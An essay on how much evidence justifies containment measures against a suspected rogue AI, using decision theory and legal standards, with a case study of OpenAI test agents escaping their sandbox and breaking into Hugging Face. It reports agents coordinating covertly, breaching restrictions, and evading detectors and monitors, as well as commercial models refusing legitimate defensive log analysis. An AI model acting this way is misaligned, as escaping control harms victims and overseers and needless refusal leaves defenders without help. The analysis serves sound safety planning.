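# How Much Evidence to Require Before Acting Against a Suspected Rogue AI

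## What it means to act against a suspected rogue AI before it is confirmed

A rogue AI is an AI system that its developer and operator do not currently control and that pursues goals or takes actions they did not intend. If people suspect that one is operating, someone has to decide whether to cut it off, usually before the suspicion is confirmed. A suspicion is confirmed when someone able to examine the technical evidence finds that it is true. A containment measure is any step that limits what the suspected system can do, such as suspending one account or disconnecting a network. The evidentiary threshold for a measure is the amount of evidence the decision-maker must have before taking it.

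The decision normally starts with an alert, such as a server sending unexpected traffic or a stolen password being used to copy files. The people looking at the alert cannot yet tell whether the cause is a criminal, a state, a faulty program or an AI acting on its own, and the harm may be growing. Waiting gives the intruder more time, but acting may cut off an innocent customer or a service that a hospital relies on.

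A case linked to the Chinese technology company Alibaba illustrates how little an alert can establish. According to The Block's *Alibaba-linked AI agent hijacked GPUs for unauthorized crypto mining, researchers say*, the firewall of Alibaba's cloud service flagged a burst of security violations from servers where a research team was training ROME, an AI agent for coding tasks. The traffic looked like cryptocurrency mining and attempts to probe the internal network. The researchers at first took it for a conventional security incident, but their own agent was responsible. The technical paper on ROME, *Let It Flow* (2025), describes the training environments as secure and sandboxed (sealed off from other systems), which may be one reason the researchers did not suspect the agent first.

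### Harm, autonomy and the absence of human control

"A rogue AI is attacking us" contains three claims: that harmful activity is under way, that an autonomous AI is carrying it out, and that no human controls or intends it. Each claim needs its own evidence, but evidence of harmful activity may be enough to justify some measures.

Harm is the easiest to establish, since the victim's own logs are often enough evidence. A company that finds an intruder in its database can block the intruder's address and cancel the stolen password without deciding whether the intruder is a person or an AI. Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues (2026) interviewed 14 practitioners for *Signals in the Noise*, a study of how outsiders might detect AI systems beyond human control. One of them said that security operations centres, the teams that watch an organisation's network for attacks, do not currently track whether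 an attack involves AI, because the answer makes no difference to stopping the breach. That is sensible during an attack, but it also means that hardly anyone is collecting the records that would show how often an AI is responsible.

It is harder to tell whether an AI is acting autonomously. Three of those interviewees considered which signs might distinguish an AI acting alone from a human using AI as a tool. They had little faith in timing, because an AI can keep office hours to look human. Individual steps, such as how an attacker deals with a firewall, look much the same in both cases. They put most weight on the attacker's output. A human attacker does the minimum, such as disguising one function in a program, while an autonomous AI might disguise the entire codebase. Another sign is an attacker using the skill of a state agency to pursue something trivial.

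These signs are only suggestive. The interviewee who described the disguised codebase added that only a state-level actor would normally be so thorough, so that sign also points to a government. Nobody had tested the signs on a real case when the study appeared in June 2026, a month before an OpenAI agent broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Another interviewee thought looking for such signs was futile because agents use the same accounts, devices and connections as people. *Synthetic APTs* (2026), named after the security industry's term for skilled and patient hacking groups, "advanced persistent threats", argues that if an AI agent can copy the techniques of any such group, technique may stop being a good guide to who is behind an attack. By the same reasoning, an attack in the style of a known group could still come from an AI.

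The absence of human control is the hardest claim to establish, partly because it is a negative. In *Who Owns This Agent?*, Chocron, Gressel and colleagues (2026) give the example of an agent that is ordered to reduce a company's customer losses, discovers that guilt-laden messages work, and escalates to harassment. The customer cannot tell whether the company wanted this. Human control can also be partial, as when a human sets a broad task and the agent picks methods that nobody authorised. One interviewee in *Signals in the Noise* expected many real incidents to be of this kind.

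Evidence about whether an agent is rogue has to come mostly from the instructions it received and from whether its operator can stop it. Calling the operator is therefore a test as well as a containment measure, because an operator who can halt the agent on request still controls it. But the test can mislead if the agent has deceived its operator. *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026), a Brown University white paper on emergency power cuts, describes a hypothetical agent that feeds its operator falsified logs for weeks. That operator would sincerely tell a caller that nothing was wrong.

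Harm is enough to justify blocking an address, but the harder claims still matter, mainly because they determine whom to approach and what to expect next. Colgan and colleagues point out that in cases of human misuse or ordinary system failure, there is an owner whom an authority can order to act. With a rogue AI, such an order may achieve nothing, and responders then have to act against the machines and connections the AI depends on. Those measures hurt bystanders and are hard to justify on the claim of harm alone.

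The claims also nest inside one another, so confidence can only fall from one to the next. Suppose, with invented numbers, that investigators are 95% sure that harmful activity is under way. If it is, they put the chance that an autonomous AI is responsible at 60%; and if an AI is responsible, they put the chance that no human controls or intends it at 30%. Their confidence that they face a rogue AI is then

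0.95 × 0.60 × 0.30 ≈ 0.17.

Someone who wants to block an address can rely on the 95% figure, but the same alert gives only a 17% probability that a rogue AI is inside the data centre. Whether 17% is enough to justify disconnecting the data centre depends on how much harm would result from disconnecting it wrongly or from leaving a rogue AI running.

### What each party can see and do

No single party holds the evidence for all three claims.

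The developer trained the model and in many cases also runs it for customers. Chocron and colleagues assume that a company hosting a model records the input, output, time, session and account for each request. This record is the best evidence of whether a human is controlling the agent, because it includes the instructions. The company cannot see what the agent then did in the outside world. It may not even have the record, because some providers let business customers switch logging off, and a developer receives no record when someone downloads a model and runs it on private hardware. The developer holds the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), and it can suspend customers or stop serving the model. But strong systems run across many computers, and Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) notes that no single switch turns them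 off. OpenAI's stated aim, according to the same article, is "fully autonomous shutdown procedures for severe issues".

The cloud company rents out computing and can suspend accounts and switch off machines. It can see which account is using which machines, who pays, and whether an account has suddenly started many more. A security director told Bollinger and colleagues that a system of frontier capability needs at least eight to sixteen specialised chips, and some designs need seventy-two or more, which is hard to hide from the company. An agent that sends its questions to a model hosted elsewhere is much less conspicuous and can run from an ordinary laptop.

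A carrier is a company that carries internet traffic for others, such as a telecoms operator or backbone network. It can see the source, destination, volume and timing of traffic, but encryption hides most of the content. The same security director called watching for traffic to the companies that run frontier models "the single most reliable detection strategy available today". That seems too strong, because Bollinger and colleagues concede that such traffic is now so common among ordinary software developers that its volume alone is weak evidence of a rogue AI. A carrier can therefore often establish that harm is under way and sometimes has a hint of autonomy, but it can tell almost nothing about whether a human is in control. Yet it has some of the bluntest tools, such as blocking routes that thousands of other people are using.

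The state has intelligence agencies and can compel others to act, but private companies hold most of the technical evidence. One interviewee thought it "deeply unlikely" that companies would share safety data voluntarily and saw regulation as the only realistic way to get it. Compelling others to act can also be slow. Colgan and colleagues conclude that neither federal nor state officials in the United States could quickly and lawfully cut the electricity to an escaped system, and that if private firms refuse to act, the realistic route is through the courts.

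The victim sees the damage and very little else. According to Chocron and colleagues, the victim cannot tell which company's model is behind the attack, and that company cannot tell which of its many sessions is doing the damage. They propose a way to combine what the victim and the company each know.

1. An authorised body, such as a police unit or a platform's abuse team, plants a distinctive string where the agent will read it, for example an odd reference code in a support message.
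2. It notes the short period in which the agent must have read the string.
3. It asks the company hosting the model to search its logs for the string within that period.
4. A match leads to a session and an account.

This method worked almost every time in tests where no operator tried to evade it. A version for hostile operators, who might filter out odd strings, hides the signal in the meaning of the text. The method provides attribution, which means identifying the system behind an activity and the person, company or state behind it, if any. It does not show what the account holder intended, although the log it leads to may. It also works only while the agent is still running and reading, so a responder who suspends everything at the first alert may stop the harm but lose the easiest way to find its cause.

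### Containment measures, from the most reversible to the least

The table orders the main measures by how easily the person who took them can reverse them. The reasons for failure come from Colgan and colleagues.

| Measure | Who can take it | What undoing it involves | Why it may fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Watching more closely | Developer, operator | Nothing beyond stopping | The system conceals what it is doing |
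| Suspending an account or its credentials | Developer, cloud company | Restoring access to one customer | The agent holds other accounts that nobody knows about |
| Stopping a model | Developer | Restarting it for every customer | Copies run on machines outside the developer's control |
| Isolating a data centre | Data-centre operator | Reconnecting all tenants after checks | The operator is unwilling, unreachable or compromised |
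| Partitioning a network | Carriers, internet exchanges | Restoring routes across many companies | One missed path is enough to keep the system connected |

Colgan and colleagues treat cutting the power as the last resort because it is the least precise and most costly measure. It may not even work. In two recent events, data centres that lost their grid connection kept running on backup generators and batteries.

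A reversible action can still have effects that cannot be undone. An engineer can switch a model back on in minutes, but that does not give a customer back the day's work, and a patient whose hospital lost its network for an afternoon may have suffered permanent harm. For actions further down the table, these lasting losses make up more of the total harm, and more of them fall on people with no connection to the suspect system.

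In *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, Gruetzemacher (2026) sorts measures differently, by whether the problem is an accident or an adversary. For accidents, he recommends circuit breakers, which are automatic measures set up beforehand and easy to reset, like the rules that halt stock trading when prices collapse. Against an adversary, he recommends deliberate steps of increasing severity, each kept in place until someone has verified that the threat is gone. He warns that lifting containment before removing the threat brings back the original danger.

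That is a problem for provisional measures, which look like the natural compromise. Responders take them before confirmation and let them lapse or reverse them if confirmation fails. Confirmation can fail because the suspicion was wrong, but also because the evidence is slow to arrive or a capable system has hidden it. In those last two cases, ending the measure releases a rogue system. Responders who choose between a quick reset and a lasting measure are in effect betting on whether the hardest of the three claims is true.

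Gruetzemacher asks for "extremely high-confidence verification" and approval at the highest political level for responses at the top of his scale, where governments would shut down power or other critical infrastructure. He admits in a footnote that such confidence may be unlikely to come quickly. He does not say how to obtain it, because he puts verification outside the scope of his framework.

### The legal standards of proof

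Courts have dealt with a version of this problem for a long time, and they deal with it by asking for more evidence as the consequences grow. American law has five familiar standards. In ascending order:

- *Reasonable suspicion* requires specific facts that an officer can put into words, more than a hunch. It allows the police to stop someone briefly in the street.
- *Probable cause* requires a fair probability, for example that a search will turn up evidence of a crime. It supports arrests and search warrants.
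- *Balance of probabilities*, which American courts call the preponderance of the evidence, means more likely than not. It decides most civil lawsuits.
- *Clear and convincing evidence* requires that the claim be highly probable. American courts ask for it before the state commits a person to a psychiatric hospital against their will.
- *Beyond reasonable doubt* is the standard for a criminal conviction.

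Only the balance of probabilities has an obvious numerical threshold, which is anything over 50%. The US Supreme Court said in *Maryland v. Pringle* (2003) that probable cause cannot be reduced to a percentage. The invented figures from earlier still allow a rough comparison with the legal standards. At 95%, the claim of harm would probably meet any standard of proof used in a civil court. At 57%, the claim that an autonomous AI is doing the harm would be just enough to win an ordinary lawsuit. A 17% chance of a rogue AI might justify a brief police stop in the street, but a judge would want much stronger evidence before depriving anyone of liberty or property for long.

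No agreed standard of evidence exists for AI containment. A cloud company generally suspends a customer under its own contract, which may allow it to act on suspicion. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025), a report for the research organisation RAND, found no clear thresholds for when a loss of control should trigger an emergency response, and no consensus on the best warning signs. In RAND's *Infinite Potential* exercise, where participants played senior US officials facing a cyberattack by rogue AI agents, identifying the source of the attack emerged as a key need.

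The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* offers the closest thing to a common scale, using a method borrowed from intelligence agencies. It separates indicators, which are behaviours that would in theory signal a loss of control, from indications, which are documented evidence that the behaviour has occurred. Its warning levels run from 0 (nothing observed) to 5 (control mechanisms fundamentally compromised). The levels mostly track how widespread such behaviour has become across the industry, so they are useful to a minister but not much help to an engineer investigating one suspicious account.

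A threshold would also be of limited use to people who cannot tell when they have reached it. Verma (2026), in *Containing AI Agents Is Not the Same as Controlling Them*, argues that the ability to detect loss of control has fallen behind what the systems can do. According to Colgan and colleagues, one way the milder measures can fail is that people are slow to agree on whether a system is out of control. They add that a capable system could cause this failure itself by deceiving the people who would otherwise order the shutdown.

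## How the costs of error set the amount of evidence needed

Decision theory, the study of how to choose under uncertainty, provides a way to calculate a numerical threshold for evidence from how bad each kind of mistake would be. Most legal standards of proof provide no way to put a number on the threshold.

This case and its figures are invented. At two in the morning, a cloud company gets an alert about one customer's AI workload. The customer's machines are contacting unfamiliar addresses, and its account has started renting more machines. The cause could be a rogue AI or a badly configured training run. The engineer on duty can disconnect the customer's machines from everything else. Her managers can cut off the whole region, a group of data centres that serves thousands of other customers.

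### The threshold for each measure

The company can make two mistakes. A false positive is acting against a system that was not rogue, and a false negative is failing to act against one that was. Let C be the cost of acting wrongly. Let B be the harm that acting averts when the suspicion is true, minus whatever the measure costs in that case. Let p be the probability that the system is rogue. Compared with doing nothing, acting gains B with probability p and loses C with probability 1 − p, so it is the better choice on average when

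pB > (1 − p)C.

Adding pC to both sides gives p(B + C) > C, and therefore

p > C / (B + C).

Isolating the customer costs $200,000 if the suspicion is wrong, mostly in work the customer loses before the company discovers the mistake. It prevents $20 million of harm if the suspicion is right, so the threshold is 0.2 / 20.2, or about 1%. Cutting off the region costs $2 billion if the suspicion is wrong and prevents $5 billion of harm if it is right, so the threshold is 2/7, or about 29%. Cutting off the region needs much stronger evidence because it prevents 250 times as much harm but costs 10,000 times as much if it is a mistake.

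Doctors use the same rule. *The threshold model revisited* gives the probability of disease above which to treat as 1/(1 + B/H), where B is the benefit of treating someone who has the disease and H is the harm of treating someone who does not. This is equivalent to the formula above. *Piloting a new method to estimate action thresholds in medicine* gives examples of a low and a high threshold. A doctor may treat a patient for malaria even when it is not very probable, because the disease kills quickly, but will want to be nearly certain of cancer before starting chemotherapy.

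*Analysis of USSTRATCOM Strategic Instruction 534-16* (Hayes, 2026) describes a similar choice the American military has made about missile warnings, based on a partly redacted 2011 document. Commanders in a war zone have only minutes to take cover from a short-range missile, so they accept more false reports in exchange for faster warnings. A false warning of a nuclear attack on the United States could start a nuclear war, so those warnings have to be nearly free of error.

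The threshold depends on whose costs are counted. Most of the $20 million of harm may fall on strangers whose systems the rogue AI would attack. If the company counts only the $2 million it would lose itself, while still bearing the $200,000 cost of a mistake, its threshold rises from 1% to 9%. A self-interested company will therefore tend to act too late, unless the law makes it pay for the harm it fails to prevent or protects it from legal claims when it acts in good faith.

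### From an alert to a probability

The engineer now needs a value for p. She starts with the base rate, which is how often alerts of this kind turn out to involve a rogue AI. Suppose it is 1 in 5,000. A detector that catches 95% of the true cases and wrongly flags 1% of the others has flagged this alert.

The probability p that the suspicion is right is now about 1.9%, though most people would guess that it is probably right. Out of 500,000 such alerts, 100 would involve a rogue AI, and the detector would flag 95 of those. It would also flag 1% of the other 499,900, which is 4,999, so only 95 of the 5,094 flagged alerts would be real.

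Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, gives the same answer in a form that is easier to extend. It multiplies the odds by a likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable a piece of evidence is if the suspicion is true than if it is false. For this detector the ratio is 95% divided by 1%, or 95. The odds before the flag were 1 to 4,999, and afterwards they are

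(1 / 4,999) × 95 ≈ 0.019,

or roughly 1 to 53.

That is above 1%, so the engineer should isolate the customer if her only alternative is to do nothing. She will be wrong about 53 times for every time she is right. The 53 mistakes cost a total of $10.6 million and the one success averts $20 million in losses, so the policy saves society $9.4 million overall. The 53 wrongly isolated customers are still worse off, which is a good argument for compensating them.

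Security engineers have long known about this problem. Axelsson's *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* argues that the false alarm rate is the factor that limits an intrusion detector's performance. The same is true with the invented figures. A detector that caught every true case would raise p only from 1.9% to 2.0%, while one that wrongly flagged 0.1% of the other cases instead of 1% would raise it to 16%. The base rate matters just as much. *Who Wrote This?* (2026) gives the example of a detector of AI-written essays with a 5% false alarm rate. A positive result is right about 16% of the time if 1 essay in 100 is AI-written, and 95% of the time if half are.

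Real detectors of misbehaving agents do worse than the invented one. In *StepShield*, Felicia, Sasindran and colleagues (2026) tested four detectors on step-by-step records of coding agents, some of which had departed from their authorised task in a harmful way. The best detector, a language model that judged every step, caught 95.4% of the rogue runs and wrongly flagged 5.6% of the clean ones. They calculated that if 8.1% of runs were rogue, 60% of its alerts would be true. If only 1 in 5,000 runs were rogue, however, about 1 in 290 alerts (0.3%) would be true, which is too low a probability to justify even isolating one customer.

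Published accuracy figures can hide this, because researchers usually test detectors on data in which attacks are common. Abbasi, Núñez V. and Shahraki (2026), in *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, looked at eleven such evaluations and found that attacks or anomalies made up between 16% and 86% of the test samples. They also tested a separate set of detectors and calculated how these would perform when attacks are rare. One detector they had trained themselves had a respectable overall score, but would raise 12.2 false alerts for every true one if 2% of sessions were under attack. If 0.1% were, only 0.4% of its alerts would be true.

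### What a second signal adds

Suppose the company also measures traffic with network equipment that the customer's machines cannot reach. The equipment shows a large, steady outflow of data, as if something were copying a model's weights to another site. If such an outflow is 50 times more likely with a rogue AI than without one, the odds rise from 0.019 to 0.95, and p rises to about 49%.

The second signal might instead come from another program that reads the same logs as the first detector. Say it flags 90% of true cases and 1.8% of ordinary alerts, which is also a ratio of 50. That ratio doesn't apply here, because the engineer is checking alerts that the first detector has already flagged. If an unusual backup job caused a false alarm in the first program, it may well cause one in the second. If the second program wrongly flags 45% of the first one's false alarms, its likelihood ratio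 is 90/45, or 2, and p rises to only 3.7%.

| Evidence in hand | Combined likelihood ratio | Probability of a rogue AI | Isolate the customer? (1%) | Cut off the region? (29%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The alert alone | 1 | 0.02% | No | No |
| First detector flags it | 95 | 1.9% | Yes | No |
| Second program, same logs, also flags it | 190 | 3.7% | Yes | No |
| Separate network equipment also flags it | 4,750 | 49% | Yes | Yes |

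In an incident report, both of the last two rows would appear as "two systems agreed". Anyone reviewing a decision to cut off a region should therefore ask where each signal came from, because the number of signals is not very informative.

The last "yes" depends on a rogue AI having already spread to other machines in the region, because the $5 billion is harm that isolating one customer would not prevent. If the managers are unsure whether it has spread, they also have to multiply by the probability that it has. At 49%, they can justify the regional measure only if they think there is at least a 59% chance that a rogue AI, if there is one, has spread.

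Nuclear warning systems are the classic example of independent evidence. According to Hayes, the United States relies on "dual phenomenology", which means detecting a missile by two different physical effects. Infrared satellites detect the heat of the launch, and radars detect the missile in flight. Glare from the sun can look like a launch to an infrared sensor, but it does not produce a radar track. A second infrared satellite is useful, mainly for locating the launch, but it measures the same physical effect as the first. For a cloud company, the nearest equivalent of a radar would be a source outside the suspect machines, such as a carrier's traffic records or a report from a victim.

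### The price of waiting

So far the engineer has had to choose between acting and doing nothing. She can also wait. Suppose that a specialist team can examine the machines and give a certain answer in six hours. If she waits and the system is harmless, she saves the $200,000. If it is rogue, the harm grows for six hours before she stops it. With g for the growth in harm per hour, waiting is better when

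p × 6g < (1 − p) × $200,000.

At p = 1.9%, this means g must be less than about $1.75 million an hour. If the harm is growing faster, she should isolate the customer provisionally and let the team check afterwards. The same calculation for the region, at p = 49%, gives about $350 million an hour. So even when the evidence is strong enough to justify cutting off a region, it may be better to wait for a check, provided the check takes only six hours.

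When a suspicion can be checked before acting, there are two thresholds instead of one. *The Threshold Approach to Clinical Decision Making* (Pauker and Kassirer, 1980) derives them for doctors who can order a test before treating. The doctor should do nothing below the lower threshold, treat at once above the upper one, and order the test only in between. Suppose that harm in the invented case grows by $1 million an hour and that the specialists' check costs $10,000. The lower threshold is then about 0.07% and the upper one about 3.2%. An unexamined alert, at 0.02%, is below the lower threshold, so the specialists should not check it. They should check the first detector's flag, because 1.9% is between the two thresholds. The second program that reads the same logs was nearly useless as evidence for cutting off a region, but it raises p to 3.7%, which is enough to isolate the customer without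 waiting for the check.

Real checks are not perfect, and a poor one may not be worth waiting for. In *Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage In End-to-End Transcripts of AI Safety Research* (2026), human auditors flagged 30 of the 55 sabotaged cases and 17 of the 49 benign ones. A flag from such an auditor has a likelihood ratio of about 1.6. It would raise the engineer's probability from 1.9% to 2.9%, and an all-clear would lower it to 1.3%. Both figures are above the 1% threshold for isolating the customer, so she would isolate the customer either way and gains nothing by waiting for the audit.

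Evidence usually arrives piece by piece. The statistician Abraham Wald developed a method for handling this, the sequential probability ratio test, during the Second World War, when the American military wanted to test munitions without using up more of them than necessary. The tester sets two limits in advance, multiplies together the likelihood ratios of the observations as they come in, and stops as soon as the product crosses either limit. Wald and Jacob Wolfowitz later proved that no other test with the same error rates needs fewer observations on average. In the invented case, the upper limit is a combined ratio of about 50 for isolating the customer and about 2,000 for cutting off the region. A company can write those two numbers into its procedures before an incident, when it has more time to consider them.

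OpenAI's monitoring of its own agents is similar. Its *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) lists successive layers, starting with probes of a model's internal activity, then a reviewing model, an investigating agent, and finally a human response. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* starts from the same dilemma, that acting on every signal is too costly but ignoring signals makes the detector useless, and proposes waiting times before a response.

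Delay also reduces B. If the $20 million is the total harm a rogue AI would do and it has already done half of it, isolating the customer averts only $10 million. The threshold rises to 2%, and an alert at 1.9% no longer suffices. Felicia and colleagues measured how promptly detectors respond. Of the rogue runs that the language-model judge caught, it flagged 89% within three steps of the agent going off course. The figure for a detector built from 847 fixed patterns was 23%, no better than picking a step at random. Most of its alerts came too early, while the agent was still behaving properly. An engineer who investigated one of those alerts would have found nothing wrong and might have dismissed the case just before the agent went off course.

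### When nobody knows the base rate

The base rate of 1 in 5,000 is invented, and nobody has the data to give a better one for rogue AI. Abbasi and colleagues likewise say that the share of real sessions involving hijacked agents is small and unknown. If p depends on an invented base rate, calculating it may seem pointless.

The engineer only needs to know whether the base rate is above a threshold, not its exact value. With a likelihood ratio of 95, isolating the customer is right if more than about 1 in 9,500 alerts is caused by a rogue AI. With both independent signals, cutting off the region is right if the rate is more than about 1 in 11,900. People who could never agree on a base rate may still agree on whether it is above such a threshold. In this example, the decision to isolate is close, because the assumed base rate is only about twice the threshold for isolating.

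Companies can also measure some base rates. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) studied 8,600 real coding sessions and found severe cases of agents evading monitoring in around 2% of them, and severe cases of agents overselling their success in a similar share. Both are milder failings than escaping control altogether. IT Brief UK reported in March 2026 that OpenAI had monitored tens of millions of its agents' coding runs over five months without a single real alert at the highest severity. That suggests a rate below one in several million, but the true rate may be higher, because a monitor can miss things and an OpenAI agent broke into Hugging Face four months later. This is also a rate per run, and the engineer needs a rate per alert.

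The false alarm rate is also uncertain. Abbasi and colleagues found that, with the attack rate fixed at 2%, the share of one detector's alerts that were true ranged from 3.9% to 11.7%, depending only on how many of the harmless sessions resembled attacks.

*Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) suggests setting a detector's sensitivity by how many alerts the staff can handle. That is sensible for deciding what to investigate, but it can't determine how much evidence justifies disconnecting a customer, because the number of staff available is unrelated to how much disconnection would harm the customer.

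### When the stakes are extreme

Some people think a rogue AI could cause a catastrophe far beyond $5 billion. If one of them sets B for the regional cut-off at $100 trillion, roughly a year of the world's economic output, the threshold falls to 0.002%. This is a tenth of the base rate, so under the rule the company should cut off the region at every alert, before running any detector. The rule therefore appears to let anyone justify any action by describing a bad enough catastrophe.

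Most mistakes with the formula come from using the wrong value for B, which is the harm that this measure averts on average. A catastrophe's full cost is usually much larger. If one rogue AI in a thousand would go on to cause the catastrophe, and cutting off the region would stop one in twenty of those, B is $100 trillion × 0.001 × 0.05, or $5 billion, and the threshold is back at 29%. The one-in-twenty estimate needs particular care because a system with copies elsewhere may survive the loss of a region, in which case the company has paid $2 billion for very little benefit. B must also exclude any harm that a milder measure would have averted.

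C can be extreme too. Advocates of strong action often appeal to the precautionary principle. The 1992 Rio Declaration on the environment states it this way: where serious or irreversible damage threatens, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone "cost-effective measures". The legal scholar Cass Sunstein has objected that stronger versions of the principle give no guidance when the precautions are themselves dangerous. Cutting off a region, for example, is dangerous because hospitals and emergency services may depend on it. Most of his criticism does not apply to the Rio wording, which asks only for cost-effective measures, but deciding whether a measure is cost-effective still requires comparing B with C.

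This does not fully answer the objection. For someone who sincerely believes that a cut-off has a good chance of preventing a catastrophe, the formula gives a tiny threshold, and it cannot show that the belief is wrong. That is a reason not to let one frightened person supply B during an emergency. It is also a reason to spend money in advance on precise measures that do little harm when the suspicion is wrong. If the stakes really are that high, lowering C this way is very valuable because it lets a company act on weak evidence.

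### When someone forges the evidence

A hostile state or a criminal might want the company to cut off the region. Anyone who can fake the signals of a rogue AI can trick the company into causing $2 billion of damage, for the price of a few rented servers.

Independent sensors help less against staged attacks than against accidents. An intruder can make real machines send real traffic, which the network equipment and the logs will both report correctly. Suppose that intruders staged one in ten of the first detector's harmless alerts and always produced the second signal too. The second signal's likelihood ratio falls from 50 to about 8, and p falls from 49% to about 13%. That is well below the 29% needed for the region, but still far above the 1% needed to isolate the customer. Isolation remains a good response even if the attack is staged, because it stops the intruder from using those machines.

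Forgery is therefore mainly a problem for the measures with the largest C, which are also the ones an adversary would most like to provoke. Those measures should require at least one signal that is hard to forge. The agent's own logs are a poor choice because a capable intruder can falsify them. If the model runs on the model company's machines, the company's record of the instructions the model received is a better choice.

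An adversary can also suppress a signal. When Abbasi and colleagues added 1,200 characters of padding to the text that attackers had planted for an agent to read, one detector caught only 3% of the attacks, down from 77%. They did not test whether the padded attacks still worked. If so, the absence of an alert is very weak evidence that a system is harmless when someone competent is trying to evade detection.

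## Who knew what, and when, in the Hugging Face intrusion of July 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing inside its own research network reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face. No human had told them to. Hugging Face stopped the intrusion without knowing whose agents they were, and OpenAI learned a week later that they were its own. Both companies have since published dated accounts, so readers can compare what each company knew on a given day with what it did.

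The agents were taking ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks that tests whether a model can find and exploit weaknesses in software. OpenAI ran the test on machines with no direct internet connection and switched off some of its usual safeguards to see the most its models could do. Most of the activity came from a research model that OpenAI never meant to release, and a smaller part came from GPT-5.6 Sol, a commercial model. All times below are in UTC.

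### What OpenAI's staff saw before the intrusion

The behaviour began in May, during training. Agents that OpenAI intended to work separately started leaving notes for one another in Artifactory, a service that supplies software packages to its test machines. On 26 May they used a flaw in the same service to reach the internet. An internal team noticed the message board at around that time, and also noticed agents using the internet when the rules forbade it, according to the technical report that OpenAI published on 26 August. The report does not mention any response.

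On 26 June, agents in an ExploitGym run gave themselves administrator rights over Artifactory. The next day, a security tool raised an alert about a port sweep, in which a machine tries many network connections to see which are open. Responders traced the sweep to ExploitGym and found that the agents were using Artifactory as a message board and as a route to other parts of the network. The on-call staff still advised that there was no need to stop the run.

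OpenAI does not give their reasons. One possible reason is that ExploitGym agents are supposed to attack software, so a port sweep during the test could look normal. That would explain a relaxed view of the alert, but it is a weaker excuse for taking the same view of the message board the responders then found, because no task called for one.

Late on 4 July the agents overloaded Artifactory and it went down. The next day responders found an unauthorised user account and add-on programs that let agents run commands. They took the service offline, preserved its storage and cancelled the agents' credentials. They closed the weaknesses they had found, and the cybersecurity tests resumed on 7 July. By 00:06 on 8 July the agents were back on the internet.

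CyberScoop's *OpenAI* points out that OpenAI took Artifactory offline only after an outage of the service forced the decision. Suspicion of the agents had not been enough. OpenAI says the leaders who handled the outage did not know about the message board or what it meant, although responders had identified it eight days earlier.

### The intrusion and Hugging Face's response

The agents first took over a program that a customer of the cloud company Modal had left open to the internet, and used it as a base. On 10 July they found 14 working Hugging Face credentials in a public dataset. At 04:38 on Saturday 11 July, two weeks after the June alert, they extracted secrets from one of Hugging Face's machines. By 16:07 they were running their own commands there, and in under 13 hours they went from controlling one machine to having administrator access across several clusters.

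Their last recorded action came at 14:14 on 13 July, after Hugging Face's security team cut their network access, according to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* (2026). They had been inside for about 58 hours. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face*, which relays a Wall Street Journal report, says the attack ended two days after Hugging Face detected it, which puts detection on about 11 July. According to noze, several security tools had produced signals, but nobody connected them or raised their priority in time, and this ordinary failure seems to have caused the delay after detection. Hugging Face has since changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches a responder within minutes on any day of the week.

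Hugging Face made the intrusion public on 16 July. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported that the company had closed the way in, rebuilt the affected machines, replaced the stolen credentials and informed law enforcement. It also reported that an autonomous AI agent system had driven the attack "end to end", but that the model was "still not known". The company considered two possibilities: a commercial model whose safeguards someone had defeated, and an unrestricted open-weight model (one that anyone can download and run). Neither was correct, and both would normally imply a human attacker.

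The company was right that the attacker was an AI. It had seen many thousands of actions spread over a swarm of short-lived machines. Its co-founder Thomas Wolf also told the Journal that the intruder was browsing cybersecurity datasets and ignoring anything a human attacker could sell. This resembles a sign practitioners had suggested in *Signals in the Noise* the month before, an attacker using great skill to pursue something trivial. But the Journal published his remark only after OpenAI had come forward, so it is unclear how much weight the company gave this sign at the time.

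### The safeguards that blocked Hugging Face's analysis

Hugging Face had to go through more than 17,000 recorded actions to work out what had happened. Many of the records came from the agents' own base. *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) reproduces the company's explanation that it retrieved some of the agents' logs from there while stopping the intrusion. In this case, cutting off the agents yielded evidence about their source instead of destroying it.

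Hugging Face first gave the logs to commercial AI models, which refused much of the work because the logs were full of real attack commands and the model companies' safeguards could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. Hugging Face did not name the models in its first disclosure, in July, but *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026) reports that they were Anthropic's Opus and Fable. Hugging Face then switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, and ran it on its own machines, so the analysis did not send the stolen credentials outside the company. It says the analysis then took hours instead of the usual days.

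The refusals were false positives, which an AI company cannot easily avoid because anyone can paste in malicious code and claim to be investigating a break-in. A refusal hinders the victim when it most needs to know what it is facing. Checking defenders' identities in advance would help. OpenAI did this for Hugging Face after the intrusion, by adding it to a programme that gives approved defenders access with fewer restrictions. Hugging Face advises having a capable model tested and ready to run in-house before an incident.

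It is hard to say how long the refusals delayed the response. Hugging Face describes them as an obstacle to analysing the logs, which suggests they slowed confirmation more than containment, although Tom's Hardware credits the Chinese model with helping to end the attack. The analysis mattered for containment too, because a company that doesn't know which credentials an intruder holds cannot be sure it has cancelled them all. The agents had disguised their traffic, and according to noze, a simple search of the logs found only a quarter of the secrets they had taken.

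### How the two companies matched their evidence

OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, as a customer, to ask whether the breach had affected its data. The developer and the victim together had most of the evidence, but neither had any reason to compare its evidence with the other's.

At 12:03 on 19 July, a security tool at OpenAI raised an alert about unusual activity involving Artifactory's access permissions. Responders began stopping the ExploitGym runs at 17:37, five and a half hours later. In the meantime, the agents read 956 of OpenAI's stored secrets and took control of one of the machines that the test environment ran on. Nobody had yet connected the activity to Hugging Face.

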